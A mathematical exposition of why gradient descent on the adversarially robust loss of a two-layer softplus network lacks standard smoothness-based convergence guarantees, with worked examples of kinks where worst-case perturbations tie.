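# Why gradient descent on the robust loss of a two-layer network lacks the usual convergence guarantees

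## The network, the robust loss and what a convergence guarantee says

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. The classifier is a neural network, a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label that depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training uses gradient descent to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network labels its training examples badly. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Adversarial training uses the same procedure to lower the robust loss, which scores each example by the highest loss an attacker could cause by altering it.

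For ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, a short textbook argument shows that every gradient descent step lowers the loss if the step is small enough. The argument fails for the robust loss. Proving that adversarial training converges, or judging such a proof, requires knowing which part of the argument fails and what kind of guarantee still holds.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

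An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an input that the network gets wrong even though it is almost indistinguishable from a natural one. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Ordinary training offers little protection, because a low average loss on natural inputs does not directly constrain the loss on nearby inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) complained that the defences of the time came without any clear guarantee, so nobody could be sure that a given attack had found the worst input or that a given defence excluded a whole class of attacks.

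Their remedy was to fix in advance the set of changes the attacker may make, and then choose the weights that minimise the loss at the worst allowed input. This is a min-max problem in which the attacker carries out the inner maximisation and the trainer the outer minimisation. The approach is appealing because a loss that is small at the worst allowed input is small at all of them, so no allowed attack succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

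The inner problem, finding the allowed input with the highest loss, is hard because the loss can have many separate local maxima as the input varies. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and returns it to the allowed set whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is encouraging, but they conceded that an isolated input with a much higher loss could still exist.

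### The network and its two losses

The setting here follows Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*. An input $x$ is a vector of length at most $C$, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The network is

$$f(x;W) = \sum_{s=1}^{m} a_s\,\varphi(\langle w_s, x\rangle).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector $w_s$ and applies the activation function $\varphi$. The number $m$ is the width. The network's output is the sum of the hidden units' results with weights $a_s$, and its sign is the predicted label. Each output weight $a_s$ has absolute value $1/\sqrt m$. Training changes only the hidden weights, which are collected in the matrix $W$.

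The activation is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and $H$-smooth, meaning its slope changes at a rate of at most $H$. Softplus, $\varphi(u)=\ln(1+e^u)$, satisfies both conditions with $H=1/4$. ReLU, $\max(0,u)$, is not $H$-smooth because it has a corner at zero. Because the activation is smooth, it cannot be the source of any corner in the network's robust loss.

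The logistic loss turns the signed score $z = y f(x;W)$ into a penalty, $\ell(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z})$. A score of 0 costs $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, a confident correct score of 3 costs 0.049, and an equally confident mistake costs 3.049. The slope of $\ell$ lies between $-1$ and 0 and its second derivative never exceeds $1/4$. Averaging over $n$ training examples gives the ordinary loss,

$$F(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i f(x_i;W)\big).$$

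For the robust loss, let $B(x)$ be the perturbation set, the inputs an attacker may substitute for $x$. Usually it is the set of inputs within a distance $\alpha$ of $x$, and $\alpha$ is then the perturbation radius. Zhang and colleagues allow any set at all, so long as the perturbed inputs still have length at most $C$. Then

$$F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)} \ell\big(y_i f(\tilde x;W)\big).$$

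Since $\ell$ falls as the signed score rises, the worst input is the one with the lowest signed score. If the attacker isn't allowed to change the input, the two losses are equal.

If the robust loss $F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)$ is below $\ln 2/n$, every training example has a worst-case loss below $\ln 2$, so the network labels every allowed version of every example correctly. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 0.0007. At a robust loss of 0.3, an attacker could still make the network mislabel a good share of the examples.

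### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates an attack with a gradient step. Starting from weights $W_0$, it does the following at each iteration $t$:

1. Hold $W_t$ fixed and, for every training example, search $B(x_i)$ for an input $\tilde x_i$ with the highest possible loss.
2. Hold those inputs fixed and update the weights with step size $\eta$:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_W\,\ell\big(y_i f(\tilde x_i;W_t)\big).$$

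From here on, "adversarial example" means whatever perturbed input the attack returns, whether or not it fools the network. An adversarial example is optimal if no allowed input has a higher loss. Real attacks don't reach this optimum, and Zhang and colleagues use a number $\beta$ to bound the gap. The loss at the returned input is within $\beta$ of the maximum, with $\beta=0$ for a perfect attack.

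The update treats $\tilde x_i$ as a constant, although the worst input generally changes when the weights change. Mądry and colleagues regard this as the natural way to get a gradient for the outer problem, but that does not establish that the resulting step lowers the robust loss.

### Smooth, convex, subgradient

Two properties of a loss do most of the work in convergence proofs. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, define them as follows. A function $F$ is convex if

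$$F(tW+(1-t)V)\le tF(W)+(1-t)F(V)$$

for all weights $W,V$ and every $t$ between 0 and 1. The picture is a string pulled tight between two points of the graph: it never passes below the graph. A function is $L$-smooth if it has a gradient everywhere and

$$\|\nabla F(W)-\nabla F(V)\|\le L\,\|W-V\|.$$

The picture here is a bowl of fixed curvature $L$ that touches the graph at any chosen point and never dips below it elsewhere.

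Neither property implies the other. The function $|w|$ is convex but not smooth, because its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero. The function $\sin w$ is smooth with $L=1$ but not convex.

A function has no gradient at a corner, so the usual substitute is a subgradient. For a convex function, this is the slope of any line (or plane, in higher dimensions) that touches the graph at that point and stays on or below it everywhere. At the corner of $|w|$, every slope from $-1$ to $1$ is a subgradient. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, works out the case closest to the robust loss, the maximum of several differentiable convex functions. Where one function is strictly largest, its gradient is the only subgradient. Where two tie for largest in one dimension, the subgradients are their two slopes and every value in between.

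The robust loss is also a maximum, taken over perturbed inputs, but the functions inside it need not be convex, so the touching plane may cut through the graph. The working definition of a subgradient for the robust loss therefore keeps only the part that still applies. At a kink, a point where worst perturbed inputs tie and their gradients differ, a subgradient is any weighted average of the gradients at the tied inputs.

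### The descent lemma

A descent direction is one in which every small enough step lowers the loss. If the loss is differentiable and its gradient is nonzero, the negative gradient is a descent direction. If the loss is also smooth, the descent lemma gives the training algorithm a step size small enough to guarantee the decrease.

**Lemma.** If $F$ is $L$-smooth and $\eta>0$, then

$$F\big(W-\eta\nabla F(W)\big)\ \le\ F(W)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(W)\|^2 .$$

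*Proof.* Write $D=-\eta\nabla F(W)$ for the step and follow the loss along the straight path from $W$ to $W+D$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$F(W+D)-F(W)=\langle\nabla F(W),D\rangle+\int_0^1\langle\nabla F(W+tD)-\nabla F(W),\,D\rangle\,dt .$$

The first term is the change in loss if the gradient stayed constant along the path. The integral is the error in that assumption. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the weights have moved by $t\|D\|$, so by smoothness the gradient has changed by at most $Lt\|D\|$, and the integral is at most $\int_0^1 Lt\|D\|^2dt=\tfrac L2\|D\|^2$. Substituting $D=-\eta\nabla F(W)$ leaves $-\eta\|\nabla F(W)\|^2+\tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla F(W)\|^2$, which is the claimed bound. ∎

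The bracket $1-\eta L/2$ is positive exactly when $\eta<2/L$, so any such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at $\eta=1/L$, where it equals $\|\nabla F(W)\|^2/(2L)$. The limit $2/L$ is sharp, because on the parabola $F(w)=Lw^2/2$ a step size of exactly $2/L$ moves $w$ to $-w$, where the loss is the same, and any larger step size increases the loss.

The proof does not use convexity. The only step that can fail is the bound on how much the gradient changes along the path, and a jump in the gradient breaks that bound. The proof needs smoothness only on the segment between the old weights and the new ones. In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2020) use this fact. They bound the curvature by some $M$ on that segment and take $\eta\le 1/(3M)$, so each step lowers $F$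 by at least $\tfrac56\eta\|\nabla F\|^2$.

### Ordinary training satisfies the lemma

To apply the lemma to the ordinary loss one needs a value for $L$, and a bound on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, supplies it. Take a single example and differentiate $\ell(yf(x;W))$ twice with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla^2\ell = \ell''(yf)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+y\,\ell'(yf)\,\nabla^2 f .$$

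In the first term, the gradient of $f$ with respect to $w_s$ is $a_s\varphi'(\langle w_s,x\rangle)\,x$, whose length is at most $C/\sqrt m$. Summing the squared lengths over the $m$ units gives $\|\nabla f\|^2\le C^2$. Since $\ell''\le 1/4$, the term has norm at most $C^2/4$.

In the second term, no hidden unit's weights interact with another's inside $f$. So $\nabla^2 f$ consists of separate blocks $a_s\varphi''(\langle w_s,x\rangle)\,xx^{\top}$ along the diagonal, one per unit, and its norm is that of the largest block, at most $HC^2/\sqrt m$. The factor $\ell'$ is at most 1 in size. Averaging over examples cannot increase the bound, so

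$$\|\nabla^2F(W)\|\ \le\ C^2\Big(\frac14+\frac{H}{\sqrt m}\Big).$$

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023) obtain the same structure for a general family of losses in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*. They round the loss's constants up to 1, which gives 1 instead of the sharper $1/4$ obtained from the logistic loss's actual constants.

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, do the calculation for the squared loss, where the second term does not shrink as the width grows. The slope of the squared loss grows with the prediction error, which can be as large as $\sqrt m$ times the bound on the activation. This cancels the $1/\sqrt m$ factor. They have to assume a bounded activation to get a finite constant. The logistic loss avoids the problem because its slope never exceeds 1.

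A network with two softplus units is small enough to check by hand. Here $m=2$, $H=1/4$, and inputs have length at most $C=1$. The bound is $0.25+0.25/\sqrt2\approx0.43$, so every step size below about 4.7 lowers the loss. Suppose the only training example is one-dimensional, $x=1$ with label $+1$, the output weights are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, and the hidden weights start at zero. The score is then 0, the loss is 0.693, and the squared gradient norm is 0.0625. A step with $\eta=1$ should lower the loss by at least $0.787\times0.0625\approx0.049$. The loss actually falls to 0.633, a drop of 0.061.

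The loss of the same tiny network is not convex. With the second hidden weight fixed at 0, the loss is 0.836 when the first weight is $-1$ and 0.498 when it is $+1$. If the loss were convex, its value at the midpoint would be at most the average of these, 0.667, but it is 0.693. Gradient descent still lowers the loss at every step.

If an attacker chose one perturbed input per example and never changed it, the same Hessian bound would hold, because perturbed inputs obey the same length limit $C$, and the lemma would still apply. Any failure of smoothness in the robust loss must therefore come from switching from one worst input to another.

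### What "converges" can mean

The loss can fall at every step without training ever reaching good weights. Suppose the step sizes start at 1 and halve each time. Every step still lowers the ordinary loss of the two-unit network, but the step sizes add up to at most 2 and the gradient's norm is never more than $C$, so the weights can't move further than $2C$ from where they began. If the good weights are further away than that, training stalls before reaching them.

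With a constant step size one can say more. Add up the descent lemma over $T$ steps. The intermediate losses cancel, and since the loss is never negative,

$$\min_{0\le t<T}\|\nabla F(W_t)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{F(W_0)}{\eta(1-\eta L/2)\,T}.$$

So at least one of the visited points is nearly stationary, meaning its gradient is close to zero. Weissmann gives this $1/T$ rate for both the smallest and the average squared gradient norm. For the two-unit network with $\eta=1$, at least one point visited in a thousand steps is guaranteed to have a gradient norm of at most 0.03.

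A near-stationary point can still have a high loss. If both hidden weights of the two-unit network are $-10$, softplus is almost flat, so the gradient norm is about 0.00002, far below the threshold in the thousand-step guarantee. But the two units cancel, so the score is 0 and the loss is 0.693, which is no better than a coin toss. Training could end here and still satisfy a theorem that guarantees near-stationary points.

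Reaching small loss is what a user of the network actually wants, and it takes an extra ingredient. Convexity is the classical one. For a convex, $L$-smooth loss with a minimiser $W^*$ and $\eta\le1/L$, Garrigos and Gower prove that

$$F(W_t)-F(W^*)\le \frac{\|W_0-W^*\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

The loss of a network is not convex in its weights, but for ordinary training other conditions can guarantee convergence. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the initial loss is at most $1/n^{1+c}$ for a suitable constant $c>0$, and show that gradient descent then drives the loss to zero at a rate of $1/t$, whatever the width. They also show that for wide networks and data in four well-separated clusters, one step from random weights brings the loss below this threshold with high probability.

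Taheri and Thrampoulidis assume width instead. For a network with equally many positive and negative output weights, pick any comparison weights $W$. If the network is wide enough for the distance $\|W-W_0\|$, and that distance is not too short for the number of steps, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T F(W_t)\ \le\ 2F(W)+\frac{5\,\|W-W_0\|^2}{2\eta T}.$$

The bound is useful only if good weights exist near the initial weights $W_0$, and the required width grows with the fourth power of the distance from $W_0$ to the comparison weights $W$. For softplus and inputs of length at most 1, the paper's condition requires roughly $20\,\|W-W_0\|^4$ units, which is more than 12,000 at distance 5.

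The left-hand side of that bound is an average over the whole run, but people usually keep the final weights. Taheri and Thrampoulidis use the descent lemma to extend the bound to those weights. If the loss falls at every step, its last value is the lowest, so it cannot exceed the average. Garrigos and Gower use the falling loss in the same way to get their bound for the last iterate (the weights at the final step).

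When the loss does not fall at every step, the last iterate may not be the best one, and its loss can even exceed the average. For example, if a run has losses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the lowest is 0.2, but the final weights have a loss of 0.6. A bound on the average loss also bounds the loss of the best iterate, since the lowest of a set of numbers cannot exceed their mean, but it places no comparable limit on the loss of the last iterate.

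Nor does a bound on the average loss say anything, in general, about the network one gets by averaging the weights. For convex losses it does. Weissmann uses this to handle convex losses with corners: with a constant step size $\eta$ and subgradients of norm at most $M$, the averaged weights come within

$$\frac{\|W_0-W^*\|^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{M^2\eta}{2}$$

of the minimum after $T$ steps. The first term vanishes with longer training. The second does not, and only a smaller step size reduces it. For a non-convex network even this route is closed, because the loss at the averaged weights can exceed the average of the losses.

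Zhang and colleagues state that, without additional assumptions about the data, they cannot guarantee that adversarial training decreases the robust training loss, and they attribute this to the loss's lack of smoothness. The optimisation guarantee in their conference slides therefore bounds $\min_{0\le t\le T}F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)$, the robust loss of the best iterate.

To use such a guarantee, the trainer has to find the best iterate by saving the weights during training and measuring the robust loss of each saved set with an attack. If the attack understates each loss by up to $\beta$, the weights with the lowest measured loss may have a robust loss up to $\beta$ above that of the true best. With a weak attack, the selected weights may just be the ones on which the attack failed.

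## Is the robust loss smooth? Finding the kinks

The robust loss is not smooth, even when every function used to build it is. By the Hessian bound above, each fixed perturbed input gives a smooth loss surface over weight space, and the robust loss of an example is the maximum of these surfaces at each point. Where the maximum switches between two surfaces that cross at an angle, the robust loss is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. We can work this out in full for a network with two hidden units and one training example.

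### Danskin's theorem

The slope of a maximum has a classical formula, due to Danskin, which Mądry and colleagues state in an appendix. Take a single example, write $g(W,\tilde x)=\ell(yf(\tilde x;W))$ for the loss at a perturbed input, and let

$$r(W)=\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)} g(W,\tilde x)$$

be the example's robust loss. The theorem has three conditions:

- The perturbation set $B(x)$ is nonempty and compact, which for a set of vectors means closed and bounded.
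- For each fixed $\tilde x$, the loss $g$ is differentiable in the weights.
- The gradient $\nabla_W g(W,\tilde x)$ is continuous in $W$ and $\tilde x$ together.

Then $r$ has a slope in every direction $D$, and the slope is

$$r'(W;D)=\max_{\tilde x\in B^*(W)}\langle \nabla_W g(W,\tilde x),\,D\rangle,$$

where $B^*(W)$ is the set of worst inputs at $W$. If there is only one worst input, $r$ has an ordinary gradient at $W$, equal to the gradient of $g$ at that input.

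The reason is easiest to see with finitely many perturbed inputs. If the weights move a small enough distance in direction $D$, any input whose loss was below the maximum stays below it, so only the inputs tied for the maximum matter. Their losses may change at different rates, and the maximum follows the loss that rises fastest or, if all of them fall, the one that falls slowest. Compactness and continuity extend this to infinitely many inputs.

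A smooth activation and the logistic loss satisfy the second and third conditions. The first condition restricts the attacker only mildly. A closed ball or a finite list of altered images satisfies it, but an open ball may contain no worst input.

The formula also gives a test for kinks. If a function has a gradient, its slopes in directions $D$ and $-D$ cancel. For the robust loss, they add up to

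$$r'(W;D)+r'(W;-D)=\max_{B^*(W)}\langle\nabla_W g,D\rangle-\min_{B^*(W)}\langle\nabla_W g,D\rangle .$$

This is positive for some $D$ exactly when two tied inputs have different gradients. It is never negative, so ties can only bend the loss upwards, like the corner of $|w|$. Averaging over examples therefore cannot remove these kinks, because no tie bends the loss downwards to cancel them.

In a two-layer softplus network, tied inputs hardly ever share a gradient, so a tie almost always makes a kink. The gradient with respect to hidden unit $s$'s weights $w_s$ is $y\,\ell'(yf)\,a_s\,\varphi'(\langle w_s,\tilde x\rangle)\,\tilde x$. Since $\varphi'$ is always positive for softplus, this is a nonzero multiple of $\tilde x$, with the same sign for every tied input. Two tied inputs that point in different directions therefore have different gradients.

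At a kink, the gradient at any of the worst inputs is still a subgradient. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to justify its training updates. But such a gradient may not give a descent direction, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports a case where following it raises the robust loss.

### The linear model

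In a linear classifier, $f(x;w)=\langle w,x\rangle$, one can write down the worst input. Suppose the attacker may add any $\delta$ with Euclidean length at most $\alpha$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most such a change can take off the signed score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is $\alpha\|w\|$, and $\delta=-y\alpha w/\|w\|$ achieves it. So

$$r(w)=\ln\!\big(1+\exp(-y\langle w,x\rangle+\alpha\|w\|)\big).$$

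Away from $w=0$ there is one worst input and the loss is differentiable. At $w=0$ the classifier's output doesn't depend on its input, so every allowed input gives the same loss. For a direction $D$ of length 1, Danskin's formula gives the slope $\tfrac12(\alpha-y\langle D,x\rangle)$. The slopes in directions $D$ and $-D$ add up to $\alpha$, but they would add up to 0 if the loss were differentiable there. The loss therefore has a kink at $w=0$, which gets sharper as the radius $\alpha$ grows.

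The kink also affects the loss near $w=0$. The term $\alpha\|w\|$ contributes a curvature of $\sigma(u)\,\alpha/\|w\|$ in every direction perpendicular to $w$, where $u$ is the exponent in $r(w)$ and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the slope of $\ln(1+e^u)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $u$ near 0, this curvature is about 0.05 at $\|w\|=1$ and about 50 at $\|w\|=0.001$. Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) get the same ratio of radius to weight norm when they compute the curvature at the optimal weights in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*.

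Gradient descent can avoid this kink if it starts with a loss below $\ln 2$, the loss at $w=0$. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that the loss is smooth on any region that keeps a minimum distance from zero, and that a run with such a start can stay in one. The gradient is never longer than $C$, the bound on the length of the inputs, so weights with a loss of 0.6 or less must have norm at least $(\ln 2-0.6)/C$. With $C=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this minimum is 0.093, the curvature there is at most about 1.33, and every step size below 1.5 lowers the robust loss.

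Such a start does not always exist. If the mean of the vectors $y_ix_i$ over the training set has length at most $\alpha$, the slope of the average loss at $w=0$ is zero or positive in every direction. The linear robust loss is convex, so its minimum is then at the kink.

The kinks are in different places for other attacks. For an attack limited in any norm, Hayes and colleagues replace $\|w\|$ with the dual norm, the largest value of $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ when $\delta$ has norm at most 1. A max-norm attack may change every coordinate by up to $\alpha$, and its dual norm is $\sum_i|w_i|$. Each absolute value has a corner at zero, so there is a kink on every hyperplane $w_i=0$. Crossing that hyperplane changes the $i$-th component of the gradient by $2\alpha\,\sigma(u)$. A linear classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 of these hyperplanes, and the weight vector crosses one whenever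 a weight changes sign.

Kanai and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Under a Euclidean attack, the worst input slides around a sphere as the weights change direction. The worst input under a max-norm attack stays at one corner of a cube until a weight changes sign, then jumps a distance $2\alpha$ along an edge. They describe the plotted loss as discontinuous at these places, but only its gradient jumps. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) adds the $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the total absolute change. It places kinks wherever $|w_i|=|w_j|$, which is slightly too many. The dual norm is now the largest $|w_i|$, so kinks occur only where weights tie for the largest absolute value.

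Kanai and colleagues also prove a more general rule for worst inputs that slide as the weights change. Suppose the loss is $L$-smooth in the weights for any fixed input, and its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $K$ times any change in the input. If the worst input moves by at most $R$ times the change in the weights, the robust loss is smooth with constant $L+RK$.

For a network, they apply this to a worst input strictly inside the perturbation set. If the loss curves downwards there by at least $c$ in every input direction, the worst input moves at a rate of at most $K/c$, so the local constant is $L+K^2/c$. A flatter peak therefore lets the worst input move faster, which is awkward for robust training because several defences deliberately flatten the loss as a function of the input. A similar result holds on the boundary of the set for Euclidean attacks. But both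 results hold only while the attack tracks the same local maximum, and Kanai and colleagues concede that it may switch to another during training. The next example isolates such a switch.

### A two-unit network with a kink along a line

Take a network of width 2 with softplus activation, scalar inputs and both output weights equal to $-1/\sqrt2$. The training set is the single input $x=0$ with label $+1$, and the attacker may replace it with any number in $[-1,1]$. The trainable weights are two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The loss at a perturbed input is

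$$g(w,\tilde x)=\ln\!\Big(1+\exp\frac{\varphi(w_1\tilde x)+\varphi(w_2\tilde x)}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

This network always gets the label wrong, because its score is always negative and the label is positive. The ordinary loss at $x=0$ is 1.299 for all weights, so it is smooth. Any kink in the robust loss therefore comes from the attack.

The sum $\varphi(w_1\tilde x)+\varphi(w_2\tilde x)$ is convex in $\tilde x$, and a convex function on an interval is highest at an endpoint. So the attacker need only compare $\tilde x=1$ with $\tilde x=-1$. Softplus satisfies $\varphi(u)=u+\varphi(-u)$, which gives

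$$\varphi(w_1)+\varphi(w_2)=\varphi(-w_1)+\varphi(-w_2)+(w_1+w_2).$$

The left side belongs to $\tilde x=1$, and the first two terms on the right belong to $\tilde x=-1$. The larger of the two is

$$S=\varphi(-w_1)+\varphi(-w_2)+\max(0,\,w_1+w_2),$$

and the robust loss is $\ln(1+\exp(S/\sqrt2))$. The worst input is $+1$ when $w_1+w_2$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. On the line $w_1+w_2=0$ the two inputs tie.

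The gradient of the robust loss jumps everywhere on that line. As the weights cross it, the gradient of $\max(0,w_1+w_2)$ changes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, while the softplus terms change smoothly. The chain rule multiplies this change by the slope of the outer function, $\sigma(S/\sqrt2)/\sqrt2$, so the jump has length $\sigma(S/\sqrt2)$. Since $S$ is at least $2\ln2$, this length is at least 0.727.

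At $w=(1,-1)$, for example, the robust loss is 1.425. The gradient is about $(0.393,\,0.144)$ at $\tilde x=1$ and $(-0.144,\,-0.393)$ at $\tilde x=-1$. By Danskin's formula, the loss rises at a rate of 0.38 in both directions perpendicular to the line, and falls at a rate of 0.18 along the line towards the origin. The graph is a V-shaped valley whose floor slopes down to $w=(0,0)$, where the robust loss has its only minimum, 1.299. The best weights therefore lie on the kink.

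The robust loss in this example is convex, because the loss at each fixed input is convex in $w$ and a maximum of convex functions is convex. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that robust losses in general inherit convexity from the loss at each fixed input. So any problem with gradient descent here comes from the kink alone.

Replacing softplus with ReLU in the example would add kinks with a different cause. The gradient would also jump across both axes, $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0$, where a hidden unit switches on or off at the current worst input. These jumps would occur even if the attacker always used the same nonzero input, and they also occur in ordinary training of ReLU networks. A smooth activation removes them but not the kink on $w_1+w_2=0$. That kink remains even with a gentler version of softplus, $\varphi_k(u)=\ln(1+e^{ku})/k$ with small $k$,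 because $\varphi_k(u)=u+\varphi_k(-u)$ still holds and so the term $\max(0,w_1+w_2)$ is unchanged.

### Do kinks matter if training almost never lands on one?

A line has no area, so weights drawn at random from the plane miss it with probability one. Mądry and colleagues make a similar argument about the corners that ReLU and max-pooling introduce (max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values). They write that because these corners have measure zero, "we will never encounter the problematic points" in practice. One could say the same about ties between worst inputs. Danskin's theorem also implies that the robust loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near any point, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a gradient almost everywhere.

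So the premise is right, and it is enough for computing a gradient. But the descent lemma also needs its smoothness bound, and two points on opposite sides of a kink violate any such bound when they are close enough. In the running example, the weights $(1,-0.999)$ and $(1,-1.001)$ are 0.002 apart, and neither lies on the kink. Their gradients differ by about 0.76, so a smoothness constant would have to be at least 380. Halving the distance doubles that number. If we hold either perturbed input fixed, a constant of 0.43 is enough.

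Gradient descent with a finite step size can be affected by the kink without landing on it, because a step can jump over it. In the example, the gradient has a component pointing straight away from the line $w_1+w_2=0$, with size between 0.36 and 1 on both sides. Each step therefore moves the weights towards the line by at least $0.36\eta$, and any weights closer than that cross it on the next step. These weights form a band around the kink with a width of order $\eta$. The band has positive area, and a smaller step size narrows it but doesn't remove it.

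Training enters the band in ordinary runs, not only by bad luck. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at distance 1 from the line, gradient descent crosses the line within 28 steps. It then stays within 0.1 of the line, because each step either moves closer or crosses and lands within $\eta$ on the other side. A proof that ignores these crossings therefore leaves out most of the run, though how they affect the loss is a separate question.

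Not every kink attracts the weights like this. If the loss falls in the same direction on both sides, at different rates, gradient descent crosses the kink once and continues. Sometimes training starts on a kink. Zero is a common starting point for linear models, and the Euclidean attack creates a kink there. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) start a linear-regression simulation at zero in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*.

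Averaging over a large training set can make the robust loss behave more smoothly if the examples have kinks in different places. Each of the $n$ examples contributes only $1/n$ of its jump to the averaged gradient, which then changes in many small jumps. At the scale of a training step, these may look much like ordinary curvature, although for any finite training set there is still no smoothness constant. In the linear model, averaging doesn't help at all, because the kinks of all the examples coincide. Under a max-norm attack, every example has a kink at $w_i=0$, and the jump in the averaged gradient does not shrink as $n$ grows.

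This is one of two sources of non-smoothness that Xing and colleagues identify, and it produces kinks at certain weights whatever the training data. The other is a close fit to the data. When the loss on an example is almost zero and nearly flat in the input, the attacker has no preferred direction, so the numerical attack becomes unstable, and so do the training updates. A related effect appears in linear regression with squared loss, where the Euclidean robust loss is $(|\langle w,x\rangle-y|+\alpha\|w\|)^2$. This loss has a kink wherever the model fits the example perfectly, because the attacker can then do equal damage by pushing the prediction up or down. The logistic loss has no such kink in the linear model, because the attacker always tries to lower the signed score.

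Xing and colleagues propose adding random noise to the weights and inputs so that training avoids the kinks with high probability. Even then, the smoothness constant in their analysis is proportional to $1/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ sets the distance kept from the kinks, and the step size must be at most of order $\zeta$.

### Approximate smoothness

If the gradient can jump, one can at least bound the jump. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, do this with a weaker condition that they call approximate smoothness. In the notation used here, with $\nu$ for the allowed error, it reads

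$$\|\nabla F(W)-\nabla F(V)\|\le L\|W-V\|+\nu .$$

With $\nu=0$ this is ordinary smoothness. With $\nu>0$ it allows the gradient to jump by up to $\nu$ between points that are arbitrarily close.

The robust loss satisfies it with $\nu=2K\alpha$, where $K$ again measures how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. Let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde v$ be worst inputs for $W$ and $V$. The proof compares the gradients in two steps. Changing the weights from $W$ to $V$ with the input fixed at $\tilde x$ changes the gradient by at most $L\|W-V\|$. Changing the input from $\tilde x$ to $\tilde v$ with the weights fixed at $V$ then changes it by at most $2K\alpha$, because both inputs lie within $\alpha$ of the original and so are at most $2\alpha$ apart.

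This inequality is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a kink exists. Kanai and colleagues make this point against a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, which derived the same bound and concluded from its constant term that the robust loss is not smooth. If the worst input moves gradually with the weights, the second stage contributes only a small change and the loss is smooth. An explicit tie, such as the one on $w_1+w_2=0$, does show that there is a kink.

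The running example confirms that the error should grow in proportion to the radius. If the attacker may use inputs in $[-\alpha,\alpha]$, the same derivation gives a jump of length $\alpha\,\sigma(S/\sqrt2)$, with $S$ computed from the weights $\alpha w_1$ and $\alpha w_2$. This length is always between $0.727\alpha$ and $\alpha$.

Xiao and colleagues assume that one constant $K$ works for all weights. But in a two-layer network with vector inputs, the sensitivity of $\varphi'(\langle w_s,\tilde x\rangle)$ to the input grows with the length of $w_s$, so a finite $K$ exists only if the weights stay bounded. A cruder bound of $2C$ on the jumps always holds, because no gradient in this setting is longer than $C$.

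How much of the descent lemma does this rescue? Xiao and colleagues prove a version with an extra term, $\nu$ times the length of the step. Inserting a gradient step with gradient $\nabla F(W)$ gives

$$F\big(W-\eta\nabla F(W)\big)\le F(W)-\eta\,\|\nabla F(W)\|\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(W)\|-\nu\Big].$$

The bracket is positive only if the gradient is longer than $\nu/(1-\eta L/2)$. Reducing the step size brings this threshold down towards $\nu$ but never below it. The lemma can still guarantee progress when the radius is small and the loss is steep, as may happen early in training, but not once the gradient is shorter than $\nu$.

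In the running example, approximate smoothness gives no guarantee at any point. Far out along the kink the jump approaches $\alpha$, so $\nu$ must be at least $\alpha$, while every gradient is shorter than $\alpha$ and therefore than $\nu$. Weakening the attack doesn't help, because the gradients shrink along with the jumps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that approximate smoothness does not improve the convergence rate beyond what is known for non-smooth functions in general.

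Xing and colleagues are interested in smoothness because of its role in stability theory, which studies how much the trained weights change when one training example is replaced. Small changes imply that performance on the training set carries over to new data. For convex, smooth losses with gradients no longer than $M$, the change after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples is at most of order $M\eta T/n$. Xing and colleagues show that adversarial training can be less stable by constructing a smooth, convex ordinary loss for which gradient descent on the robust loss moves the weights by at least order $\eta\sqrt T+\eta T/n$, up to a fixed cap. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the $\eta\sqrt T$ term is 100 times the $\eta T/n$ term, ignoring constants.

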